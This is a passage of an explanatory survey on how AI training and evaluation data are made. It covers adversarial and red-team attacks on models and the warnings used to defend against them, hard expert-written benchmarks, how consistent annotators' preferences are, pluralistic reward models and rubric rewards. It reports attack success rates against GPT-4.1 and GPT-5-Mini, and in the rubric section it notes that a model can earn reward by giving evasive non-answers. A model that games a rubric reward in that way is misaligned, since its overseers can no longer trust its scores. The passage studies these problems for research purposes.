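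With these warnings, the success rate of one type of attack on GPT-4.1 fell from 88% to 18%, and that of another from 62% to 14%. A third type still succeeded 90% of the time, down from 100%. The same small model had made almost no difference before its training, so the gains came from the labelled data. The warnings also lowered GPT-4.1's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 91.3% to 87.2%.

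Models can also write attacks, much faster than people can. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) reports that training on machine-written attacks made a small Llama model much more robust, with a 0.5% drop in helpfulness. It attributes the drop to training on attacks alone and says mixing in helpfulness data should remove it. However, successful attacks can run out. In *MART* (2023), one model attacked another over several rounds. Once only about 10% of the attacks worked, there were too few successes to train on, and the paper suggests bringing in people at that point.

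Safety training sets now routinely mix harmless requests with harmful ones. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) describes sets with two harmless requests for every harmful one. The model learns to answer each harmful request with one of 20 stock refusals, so it doesn't practice the negotiation Bai and colleagues had in mind.

People who can adapt their attacks are still a demanding test of a trained model, no matter who wrote the attacks used in training. *IH-Challenge* (2026) describes training GPT-5-Mini to follow the right instructions when instructions conflict. The researchers had 127 paid workers attack the model before and after this training, refining each attack as they went, with bounties for success. The workers broke through on 36% of tasks before the training, with an average of 33 attempts per task, and on 12% afterwards, with an average of 52.

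## Can people still write problems that defeat the strongest models?

The 127 workers who attacked GPT-5-Mini succeeded on fewer tasks after its safety training, and they made more attempts at each one. That is good news about the model, but it also means that each successful attack took more work to find. People can still write problems that the strongest models get wrong, but doing so now tends to take specialists and prize money, and many of the apparent failures turn out to be faults in the problems.

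### What a failure costs

If an attempt to defeat a model costs c and succeeds with probability p, each success costs c/p on average. For example, at $1 an attempt, a success costs $3 when one attempt in three works and $50 when one in 50 does. The cost of a test made of 1,000 model failures then rises from $3,000 to $50,000. The real increase is probably steeper, because people spend longer on each attempt once the easy tricks stop working. Checking also costs more per success if more of the apparent failures turn out to be false, as happened in Adversarial NLI.

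Crowdworkers already had success rates this low in 2021. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) asked them to write questions to defeat an ELECTRA model, then the best on Dynabench's question-answering leaderboard. Other people confirmed a failure on only 1.86% of the questions, compared with 8.8% in earlier work against RoBERTa. The researchers attribute the drop to a more robust model and stricter checking, so the better model explains only part of it. By their measure, a confirmed failure took about 81 minutes of a worker's time.

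To bring this down, the team gave workers an assistant, a second model that suggested questions. Workers chose an answer in the passage, pressed a button and got a question they could keep, edit or throw away. The researchers randomly assigned workers to one of 20 set-ups, some without an assistant, and collected 2,000 checked questions from each. In the set-up that took the least time per confirmed failure, the assistant had been trained on the questions in *Beat the AI*. It suggested answers as well as questions, starting with the questions on which the target model had done worst. Workers beat the model 9.46% of the time, and a confirmed failure took 668 seconds, or about 11 minutes.

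The assistant did much of the work of finding questions that the model would get wrong. In another set-up, workers had no target model and no bonus for beating one, but they still got suggestions that were hard for the model. The model failed on 4.02% of their questions, more than twice the rate for workers who were trying to beat it without help.

Failures that took less effort to produce weren't always better training material. A model trained on questions from the set-up that needed the least effort per failure scored 30.3 on the hardest *Beat the AI* questions, against 26.9 for one trained on questions people wrote unaided. On question-answering tests from other sources, however, it scored lower, at 55.2 against 58.8.

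### What a hard test measures

A test needs fewer questions to distinguish between strong models if the questions are hard. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, point out that a few thousand test questions are enough to tell a model that scores 80% from one that scores 81%. Telling 98% from 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many, although in both cases the better model makes 5% fewer errors.

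But Bowman and Dahl objected to building a test from questions that one model gets wrong, because another model can then score higher by making different errors rather than fewer. Suppose model A gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and those 100 become the test. Model B gets 200 of the 1,000 wrong, but only 20 of them are questions that A also got wrong. On the new test, A scores 0% and B scores 80%, although B made twice as many mistakes on the original questions. Neither score measures how often a user would meet an error. Researchers could exploit this by pretraining a model on text that the first model never saw, so that it makes different mistakes.

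This kind of selection can also remove whole skills from a test. If the target model is good at dates, few questions about dates remain, and a new model that is bad at them loses almost no points.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured how much the choice of target model matters. They used an algorithm instead of people to pick out the hard examples. It takes a model's internal representation of each example, trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data, removes the examples that enough of them get right, and repeats the process on what is left. They filtered four existing tests with each of 18 models, then scored all 18 on every filtered version.

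Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI test. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. The models' ranking also depended on which one did the filtering. Apart from the weakest, which was already last, models usually dropped several places when the filter came from the same pretrained model, and none rose. On the two tests that recorded individual judgements, stronger filters also left more examples that the original annotators had disagreed on.

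Some of the reshuffling occurs because 18 models all score between 35% and 45%, so a handful of answers can change their order. The evidence on tests that people wrote is also thin, because Phang and colleagues could compare only two of the target models. One of those, RoBERTa, did score well below chance on the Adversarial NLI rounds written against it, while most other models scored near chance.

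Kiela and colleagues had anticipated much of this criticism of Dynabench. They proposed mixing several target models, keeping every round in use, and adding ordinary data, preferably from natural sources. Mixing targets should make a test less unfair to any one of them, but it doesn't help with contested labels, which Phang and colleagues found whichever model did the filtering. The ordinary data matter most for estimating how often a model fails in use. Kiela and colleagues conceded that they could not account for future models, and hoped that a mix of strong current ones would be close enough.

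Bowman and Dahl suggested using the method in occasional competitions, where people would try to defeat each of several systems, while researchers relied on a conventional test from day to day. Each system would be scored by how hard it was to find valid failures in it, which is in effect c/p. This avoids letting one model's errors determine the test for all the others.

### Why more rounds may not help

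Kiela and colleagues also expected that annotators would eventually find and fix any bias in the models, as long as old rounds stayed in use. In Shirali and colleagues' theory, the guaranteed gains end after three rounds, which gives some reason to doubt this. The theory assumes that each new model errs on at most a fraction ε of its training data, that annotators can find every error, that data is unlimited and, for the main results, that a perfect model exists.

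In the simplest case, the first model's training data match the material it will eventually be used on. The first model is then wrong on at most ε of that material. The second model trains on an equal mixture of the original data and the first model's errors. It is wrong on at most ε of the mixture, which means at most 2ε of either half. The two models therefore fail together on at most ε × 2ε = 2ε² of the material.

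The third model trains on three equal parts, so it can be wrong on at most 3ε of each. It fails together with the first model on at most 3ε² of the material, and with the second on at most 2ε × 3ε = 6ε². A majority vote of the three fails only where at least two of them do:

error of the vote ≤ 2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε²

If ε is 1%, the vote is wrong at most 0.11% of the time.

Further rounds don't improve much on this guarantee. If ε is 5% and the data have 20 equal parts, a model can get all of one part wrong without exceeding the allowed error. Shirali and colleagues proved that, for any number of rounds and any weighting of the votes, the worst-case error stays at ε²/8 or more. In their simulations on photographs, runs that started badly tended to stay bad.

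They also proposed a stronger design that groups every three rounds into one step. Annotators look for errors in the combined vote of a step's three models, and those errors go into the data for the next three rounds. After three steps, the final answer is decided by a vote among the three combined votes. This reduces the error to the order of ε³, or about one in a million when ε is 1%, ignoring constants.

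The researchers had hoped that the second layer would square the error again, to ε⁴, but they proved that it can't do so in general. The design already needs nine consecutive rounds, and a third layer would need 27. No project they knew of had run for more than 20 rounds.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Kiela and colleagues predicted that expert linguists would become essential as models got harder to fool. The next big effort, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), drew on a much wider range of experts. Phan, Gatti and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI collected questions from nearly 1,000 specialists at more than 500 institutions. One question is about how many paired tendons a particular small bone supports in a hummingbird. Another, according to the University of Sydney (2026), involves translating ancient Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone.

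Each question needed a short answer that a program could check and a full written solution. Before submitting a question, the writer tested it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and on two more models if it had no images. Every model had to get an exact-answer question wrong, but one model was allowed to get a multiple-choice question right, since it might have guessed.

Specialists made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got past the models. Their success rate of about 19% was ten times that of crowdworkers against ELECTRA. Using specialists raised both the success rate, p, and the cost, c. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship for anyone with an accepted question. Spread over the 2,500 questions now public, the prizes alone come to $200 per question,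 compared with about $1 for an example in Adversarial NLI. The true figure is somewhat lower because the organisers also kept a private set of questions.

Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields then reviewed the 13,000 questions. Each question got one to three reviews, mainly to help its author improve it. In a second round, organisers and trained reviewers chose the final set. But reviewers did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. The first public release had 3,000 questions, according to Scale AI. The organisers then offered rewards for finding errors, paid for students to solve a sample in full, and removed questions that were easy to answer with a web search.

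### How many of the answers are wrong?

A filter that keeps only questions that models get wrong also keeps questions whose answer key is wrong, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have this fault and models can solve 80% of the sound ones. The filter then keeps 190 sound questions and the 50 faulty ones, so 21% of the test is faulty. If models can solve 95% of the sound questions, only about 48 of those remain, and more than half of the test is faulty. Checking the answer key therefore matters more as models improve.

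Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with the official answer on 15.4% of the public questions, even after the question writers could reply. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes a much higher estimate for those subjects from FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents. When the organisers rechecked questions in biology, chemistry and health, they found disagreement on about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count. They argued that some questions draw on the writer's own experiments, which an outside reviewer can't look up. That is a fair point, but it also means that nobody else can easily confirm those answers.

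The most thorough check so far is *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. The team passed only 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The uncertain group includes questions in subjects where the team had no reliable way to check, so these counts don't show that nearly three quarters of the answers were wrong. On the revised test, eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average, and they gained 30 to 40 points on questions where the original wording or answer was wrong.

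### From 3% to 55%

The table shows how models from the exam's early days scored on the final set of public questions. The last column shows which models the organisers had used to screen the questions.

| Model | Score | Used in screening |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | Yes |
| Grok 2 | 3.0% | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 6.6% | No |
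| o1 | 8.0% | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | 8.5% | No |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4% | No |

Phan and colleagues acknowledged that the scores were low partly by design. The screening models scored above zero only because models don't give the same answer every time, so o1 might correctly answer a question it had missed during screening. The two highest-scoring models weren't used in the screening, which fits Bowman and Dahl's worry about fairness. But Grok 2 wasn't used either, and it scored below three of the four screening models in the table, so differences in ability probably explain some of the gap.

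The organisers thought models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, later ranked Claude Fable 5 first with 55.5%, just ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 54.9%. Anthropic has since released newer versions of both. It isn't clear how much higher scores can go. If the dissenting experts are right that 15% of the answers are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 85%.

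### Newer tests

Phan and colleagues planned a successor called HLE-Rolling, with regular corrections and new questions. This resembles Dynabench's rounds, and it will keep needing specialists who can write questions the latest models can't answer.

Some developers instead take new problems from real events. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Some of those flaws might have been in the model's training data, so OpenAI built another version of the test from flaws dating from June to August 2026. New flaws keep turning up, so nobody has to invent trick questions. A program can often check whether an attack worked, so people mainly choose the flaws and set up the software.

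Other tests give models a whole piece of work. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB* test for tax, a model has to go through a client's records, spot problems the client may have missed and produce reliable tax work. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes on 10.8% of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra on 4.8%. A model needs 95% on a rubric to pass, so it fails if it misses two of 20 equally weighted criteria. The low pass rates partly reflect this strictness. Surge AI sells expert-written data to AI developers, which gives it a commercial interest in showing where models fall short.

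The tax test still needs people who know tax, even though it doesn't depend on anyone writing problems that defeat a model. Unlike an attack on software, a tax return can't be run to see if it works, so someone has to decide beforehand what a good return contains and how much each part should count.

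## Do annotators' answers express real preferences, and whose?

An annotator who picks the better of two chatbot answers is often recording a preference, which nobody else can check the way one tax specialist can check another's rubric. Training still treats the choice as a measurement. This is doubtful because the annotator may have had no preference to measure, or may have had a real preference that differs from those of the people who will use the model.

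### Answers without opinions

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that on several issues, people's answers to the same survey question, asked months apart, were barely related. Many people seemed to have no opinion and to have answered only because someone asked. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that this also happens when people rate AI output, and that developers should test for it before deciding how to combine the ratings.

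The researchers place answers on a spectrum from "non-attitudes", which carry no information about what the person values, to settled preferences, which stay the same over time and under different wordings. In between are preferences that people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. These tell a developer something, but another wording might have produced a different answer. The researchers put measurement faults, such as a rater not reading the reply, in a separate category.

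One way to test whether annotators' answers express real preferences is to check them for consistency. A developer can show an annotator the same item again later, reword it, swap the order of two answers, or compare the annotator's judgements on several items that involve the same value. These tests don't show whether different annotators understand the question in the same way. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can be consistent while answering different questions.

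Ghafouri and colleagues tried this on two datasets. The first came from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), for which 1,500 people talked to language models and scored the replies on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect", recorded as 1 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of near-identical prompts where the same person had scored the replies, and in 136 of them the scores were at least 15 points apart. Only 65 of those 136 pairs also had identical replies, and it isn't odd for someone to score different replies differently.

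The strictest test left 44 cases in which a person gave different scores to the same reply from the same model to the same prompt. One person scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences made on the spot, including scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They based this partly on whether they thought anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so the counts don't independently confirm the categories. Because the researchers selected only cases where the scores differed, the 44 can't be used to estimate how often people are consistent.

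In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. On three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points between the two versions. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version. Another pair is less clearly equivalent. A careful reader might rate its two prompts differently because one asks how a security researcher would look for weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them", while the other asks for detailed steps.

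### What happens when the inconsistent annotators go

The researchers then gave each PluriHarms annotator an inconsistency score and split the group at the median. Removing the less consistent half reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts about whether the prompt was harmful. The more consistent half also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. If the other half's answers are noise, averaging the ratings doesn't cancel it out, and it makes content look safer than it is.

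The inconsistency score may not show that a rater is unreliable, because it isn't based on asking anyone the same question twice. The researchers sorted prompts into themes, such as self-harm, and measured how widely a person's ratings spread within a theme, compared with random groups of that person's ratings. Someone who rates every self-harm prompt 95 for harm counts as consistent, while someone who gives 10 to a worried parent's question and 95 to a request for methods can count as inconsistent, although she may be the more careful reader. Removing people like her would also raise the average harm rating.

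Some verdicts would probably change no matter which annotators a developer removed. In simulations with panels of five, using only the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. A random half would be a useful comparison.

Two experiments could show that the removed answers carried information. The simpler one is to have the annotators who gave them rate the same prompts again. If their ratings barely change, they had stable views that varied from prompt to prompt. The other is to train one reward model on everyone's ratings and another on only the consistent half's, then see which better predicts new judgements from both halves. Testing only on the consistent half's judgements would favour the second model. If the first model does better, filtering removed useful information. Ghafouri and colleagues leave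 open whether filtering improves reward models, but they recommend building repeats into ordinary annotation and estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 project.

### Whose preferences went into InstructGPT

InstructGPT's developers were unusually open about whose preferences they had used. The annotators were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they disagreed on about a quarter of comparisons. The researchers wrote the annotators' instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room, so the rankings partly reflect the researchers' views. OpenAI's customers determined what the prompts were about. A customer might want an app that keeps people online for as long as possible, which its users might not want, and annotators couldn't see how an answer would be used. OpenAI had chosen these customers from a waiting list that started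 with its own employees, which tilted the group towards people the employees knew.

More annotators would not have settled whose preferences to follow, because a standard reward model has only one score for each answer. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of someone who writes to a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Suppose answer A is secular and says that healing takes time, while answer B draws on the person's faith. If 60% of annotators prefer A and 40% prefer B, the reward model fits the data best when the gap between the two scores is

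r(A) − r(B) = log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405

A reward model would learn the same gap between answers A and B whether six in ten annotators always preferred A or every annotator was undecided and picked A six times in ten. Once the choices are pooled, they don't show whether annotators disagree with each other or are each undecided.

The reward model preserves the 60–40 split, but the policy may not, because a weak KL penalty magnifies small gaps in reward. With a penalty strength β of 1, the best possible policy multiplies the starting model's odds of writing A over B by 1.5, so a model that was equally likely to write either answer ends up writing A 60% of the time. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, it multiplies those odds by 1.5 to the power of 50, or about 640 million. Real training stops well short of that, but it pushes towards a model that almost never writes the answer 40% of people wanted.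 More context would help in this case, since the reward model could learn to score B higher when the prompt mentions the writer's church.

### A reward for each group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, tested how well a single reward model predicts a minority's preferences, using GPT-4 to simulate annotators from two groups with different tastes. When the groups were the same size, the reward model predicted the first group's choices 66.8% of the time and the second's 70.4%. When the first group was ten times larger, the figures were 71.6% and 42%, which is worse than chance for the smaller group.

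They instead learn a separate reward model for each group, even if nobody has recorded which group each annotator belongs to. The algorithm starts with two reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that better predicts that person's choices. It then retrains each model on the choices of its assigned annotators and repeats both steps. In the experiments, this sorted everyone correctly after four repetitions. During reinforcement learning, the algorithm checks which group gets the lower reward and updates the policy to raise that group's reward.

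Adding an answer C to the bereavement example shows how this differs from averaging. Answer C acknowledges the loss and asks what would help. The rewards are made up.

| Answer | Secular group (60%) | Religious group (40%) | Weighted average | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (secular) | 10 | 3 | 7.2 | 3 |
| B (religious) | 2 | 10 | 5.2 | 2 |
| C (asks what would help) | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7 |

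Averaging picks A, while maximising the worst-off group's reward picks C, which most people would probably consider the better compromise. But comparisons determine only the differences between a group's rewards. Adding 5 points to all of the religious group's rewards would leave those differences unchanged, yet the worst-off group would then get 8 from A and 7 from C, so the method would pick A. Somebody therefore has to decide how to line up the groups' scales. The method also gives every group the same influence on the policy, whatever its size, which is a problem if one group is made up of people who enjoy insults.

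With the same pair of simulated groups, GPT-4 judged responses by the second group's taste and preferred the MaxMin model to the model it started from 60% of the time. The figure was 45% for a model trained on a single reward with the second group outnumbered ten to one. But the MaxMin model had learned from groups of equal size, so the fairer comparison is with a single reward trained on equal groups, which reached 52%. With only 50 test prompts, that eight-point gap is about four prompts. Real groups are also much less tidy than simulated ones.

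### Keeping every rating

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate replies to prompts about gender. About three people rated each reply, and they disagreed in 85% of cases. Men rated replies as 18% less toxic than women did. But women disagreed among themselves as much as men did. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.38 for both groups. A reward model trained only on women's ratings would therefore still average over a lot of disagreement.

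The researchers trained seven models on the toxicity ratings, combining the ratings in five ways, and had GPT-4o-mini score the results. The toxicity score fell by 0.242 when they kept every rating, 0.229 when they averaged the ratings, 0.158 when they used majority vote, 0.146 when they picked one rater at random, and 0.039 when they used only unanimous ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower than models trained on men's. In this experiment, the method of combining ratings mattered more than whether women or men supplied them.

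Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries information, but their results support a narrower claim, that developers should use all the ratings they have paid for. Averaging also reduces each reply's ratings to one number, yet it did nearly as well as keeping every rating. Unanimous ratings probably did badly largely because there were so few. Reducing toxicity also differs from representing people, since a method could cut toxicity further than most raters would want.

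In an unrelated paper also titled *Position*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) go further and argue that preserving disagreement is valuable in itself. They cite an analysis of two preference datasets in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements came from plain error. They compare good practice to a court that issues one binding ruling but records the dissenting opinions. Preserving three different scores for "Hi there!" seems to have little value, but their main practical proposal, to publish each annotator's labels separately, should appeal to sceptics too, because nobody can check whether an annotator is consistent without those labels.

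Choosing a single winner also hides cases where people would accept several answers. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three replies to a prompt as acceptable or not. One of their examples is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Three people judged the replies to each of 107 prompts, and for 79% of the prompts, at least two replies were each acceptable to a majority.

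That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all replies. If they had accepted replies at random at that rate, each reply would have had a 72% chance of being accepted by a majority, and about 80% of prompts would have had at least two replies with majority acceptance. The written reasons Chua and colleagues collected are better evidence, because they show that some losing replies made sense from a local or cultural point of view.

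### Asking more people

PRISM was one of the largest attempts to find out what changes when a wider range of people give feedback. Kirk and colleagues ran it on Dynabench in late 2023 with participants born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the British and American censuses by age, ethnicity and gender. Participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. They chose their own topics, but the researchers asked for some conversations about personal values and some about controversial subjects.

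The researchers then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. Groups of 10 were more likely than groups of 100 to pick a model that the wider population rated poorly. All-male groups tended to choose models that suited other people less well. In the American sample, groups of 100 white participants seemed to choose slightly better for the whole population than representative groups did, but worse for non-white participants. No model was the favourite of more than 45% of Americans, even though people saw at most four models at a time.

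Model rankings also changed with the participants' region. One version of Llama fell seven places in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven in Africa. But rankings based on random samples of 100 people were very noisy, so some of these moves may be due to chance. PRISM's participants were also all English-speaking online workers, and the sample leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

Zhang and colleagues, mostly at Meta, found that even a wide range of people can't show their different preferences if the replies they choose between are all alike. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose between replies written to reflect different values. Preferences varied widely within every country, although most people were near the middle. The 21 models the team tested nearly always gave secular replies that stressed personal freedom, at least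 in English. A typical set of four replies from one model had only a 15% chance of including any that reflected traditional values, so people who preferred such replies usually couldn't choose one.

The team fixed this by telling the model to write four replies at once that represented diverse values, instead of sampling four independently. This raised the figure from 15% to 60%. They then fine-tuned models towards particular values, with GPT-4o choosing the preferred replies. Models trained on independently sampled replies beat the original model only about half the time, while those trained on replies written together won roughly 70% to 90% of the time. The team used this method to collect Community Alignment, a set of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people compared replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides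 on a single question.

### What is the annotator's job?

Whether a developer needs thousands of annotators depends on the annotators' role. Coyne describes three roles, in which annotators act as extensions of the designers, provide evidence or hold authority. These roles lead to different choices at each step. The table lists evidence about a fact separately from evidence about a community's views.

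| Role | Whom to recruit | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People likely to judge as the designers would | Against the designers' own answers, or by agreement between annotators | One verdict, with disagreement treated as noise |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | By agreement between annotators | Usually one verdict |
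| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Not by agreement or the designers' answers | The share of people holding each view |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Not by agreement or the designers' answers | By a rule that needs its own moral defence, with majority vote as the usual starting point |

Coyne classes InstructGPT as a case of extension. On that view, it made sense for OpenAI to screen candidates for agreement with its researchers, and the team did not need to be representative. But the instructions were a problem because they left some doubt about whose standard to apply. An annotator deciding whether an answer is "harmless" could go by company policy, public opinion or her own conscience, and Coyne suspects that this sort of confusion explains some of the disagreement between annotators.

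Annotators can't both serve as an extension of the staff's judgment and have the authority to decide for themselves. A company that invites the public to decide and then drops the people who disagree with its staff keeps the decision while appearing to share the responsibility. Coyne sees legitimate reasons for designers to keep control openly. It is their product, its words affect their reputation, and someone should remain answerable for the harm it does. The argument for giving the public authority is strongest on politically divisive questions, such as whether a chatbot should say who won a disputed election. Coyne thinks a company should seek binding public input on those questions.

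### The case for a small team

OpenAI kept its team to about 40 people so that researchers could talk easily with the full-time annotators. If two annotators understand "helpful" differently, a problem that consistency tests miss, a researcher who talks to both will probably notice and can tell them which meaning to use. PRISM participants spent an average of 70 minutes on the study, which is long enough to say what they like but not to learn a detailed policy. When the task is to apply a policy or check a dose, forty well-trained people are likely to do better than thousands who take part only briefly.

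Annotators on a team can agree because they had the same training, and their agreement is then weak evidence of what anyone else prefers. InstructGPT's developers recognised this and suggested that when a text mainly affects a minority group, annotators from that group should perhaps count for more. A team of 40 might include one or two people from that group, or none.

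## How do specialists put their knowledge into training now?

OpenAI generally told InstructGPT's annotators to skip evaluations that needed expertise they lacked. AI companies now hire doctors, lawyers and engineers for that work, and often ask them to write a rubric instead of choosing between two answers.

A comparison doesn't record the reasons behind it, so a reward model has to infer them from thousands of choices. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rubrics as Rewards* that reward models often learn superficial features instead, such as length or formatting. A rubric puts a specialist's reasons in writing, so another specialist can read them and object.

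AI companies were also under commercial pressure, which Josh Dzieza describes in *You Could Be Next* (The Verge and New York Magazine, March 2026; published in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, 凤凰网, October 2026). Dzieza writes that the industry had begun to worry that progress would level off. Chatbots trained on people's ratings sounded clever but were still too unreliable for much real work. Programming was an exception, because a computer can run code and show whether it works. Financial analysis and advertising copy have no such test, so AI companies paid specialists billions of dollars in total to write down what a good piece of work contains.

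### From a checklist to a reward

The specialist writes a prompt, such as a question a patient might ask, and then an ideal answer. She also lists the criteria for a good answer and assigns points to each. Other workers then review the result.

During training, the policy writes several answers to the prompt. An AI grader reads each answer and marks every criterion as met or not met, and software turns the marks into a reward. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, describe grading software that uses this formula:

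score = sum of (w × c) / sum of the positive w, with anything below 0 raised to 0

Here w is the number of points a criterion is worth (negative for a penalty), and c is 1 if the grader marks the criterion as met and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a pharmacist takes the earlier paracetamol rubric, whose points add up to nine, and adds a six-point penalty for recommending doses less than four hours apart.

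| Answer | 24-hour limit (+5) | Cold-remedy warning (+3) | Under 100 words (+1) | Doses too close (−6) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: friendly, but says to take tablets every two hours | 0 | 0 | +1 | −6 | −5/9, raised to 0 |
| B: long and stiff, with the correct limit | +5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5/9 = 0.56 |
| C: "Ask a pharmacist" | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 1/9 = 0.11 |
| D: short, correct and complete | +5 | +3 | +1 | 0 | 9/9 = 1 |

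Rubric training often uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does without PPO's value function. It compares each answer with the others written for the same prompt:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

The four scores average 0.42 and have a standard deviation of 0.40. The advantages are −1.05 for A, 0.35 for B, −0.77 for C and 1.47 for D, so training makes B and D more likely and A and C less likely.

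Someone also has to decide how penalties count. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that awards points for avoiding a fault and divides by the total points, here 15. "Ask a pharmacist" then scores 7/15, or 0.47, so a model can earn nearly half the reward by saying almost nothing. If penalties are subtracted instead, then once an answer's score reaches zero, further mistakes don't lower it, so training can't teach the policy that three dangerous mistakes are worse than one.

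### What 262 physicians wrote

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a test made of 5,000 health conversations. Its rubrics contain about 48,000 criteria, and 262 physicians contributed to the project. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used the rubrics for 3,474 of the conversations to grade Google's AI Overviews. Those rubrics had a median of 12 criteria each, and 30% of the criteria described something the answer should avoid.

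OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the grader. To check it, 186 of the physicians judged whether answers met criteria from a set of 34 that many conversations share. They made 60,896 judgements on 29,511 pairs of one answer and one criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against these judgements. *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the check and got 0.707.

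Macro F1 averages two scores, one for criteria that physicians marked as met and one for those they marked as not met. Each score combines the share of those criteria the grader identified with how often it was right when it gave that mark. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would match them that often. Its macro F1 would be only about 0.44, because it would never identify an unmet criterion.

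GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with one another, between 55% and 75% of the time depending on the criterion. That makes it a reasonable substitute for one more physician, but the physicians themselves split on 22.5% of the cases.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between strict and lenient physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The rest depended on the particular case. The odds that physicians disagreed were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked information or was ambiguous, but no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. Specialists could therefore reduce disagreement by writing fuller prompts, but probably not by much, since missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

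### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues, at Scale AI, were among the first to use such rubrics as a reward in training instead of only as a test. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, about 20,000 science questions. AI models wrote these rubrics instead of specialists. GPT-4o wrote the medical ones and o3-mini wrote the science ones, using a reference answer to each question.

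One of their rubrics grades answers to a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give, in the first four hours, to a 65 kg man whose blood is dangerously acidic. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric has 22 positive points, including five for using the formula and five for recommending about 150. An answer that recommended the full 780 could still earn eight points for the formula and the patient's details, and would lose one for ignoring the risk. It could therefore score 7 out of 22, or 32%, despite getting the dose badly wrong. In training, the researchers replaced these points with fixed weights for four levels of importance, but adding up the scores for each criterion still lets minor successes offset a serious error.

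They compared rubric training with two simpler methods. In one, GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. In the other, it compared each answer with the reference answer before scoring it. The best rubric method beat the first by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. These gains are relative, so a 31% gain would raise a score of 20% to about 26%. The advantage over the second method was small.

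In the best method, GPT-4o-mini read the whole rubric and gave one overall score, rather than using a formula to add up points. This makes the reward harder to inspect, but the formula's fixed weights were hard to set well.

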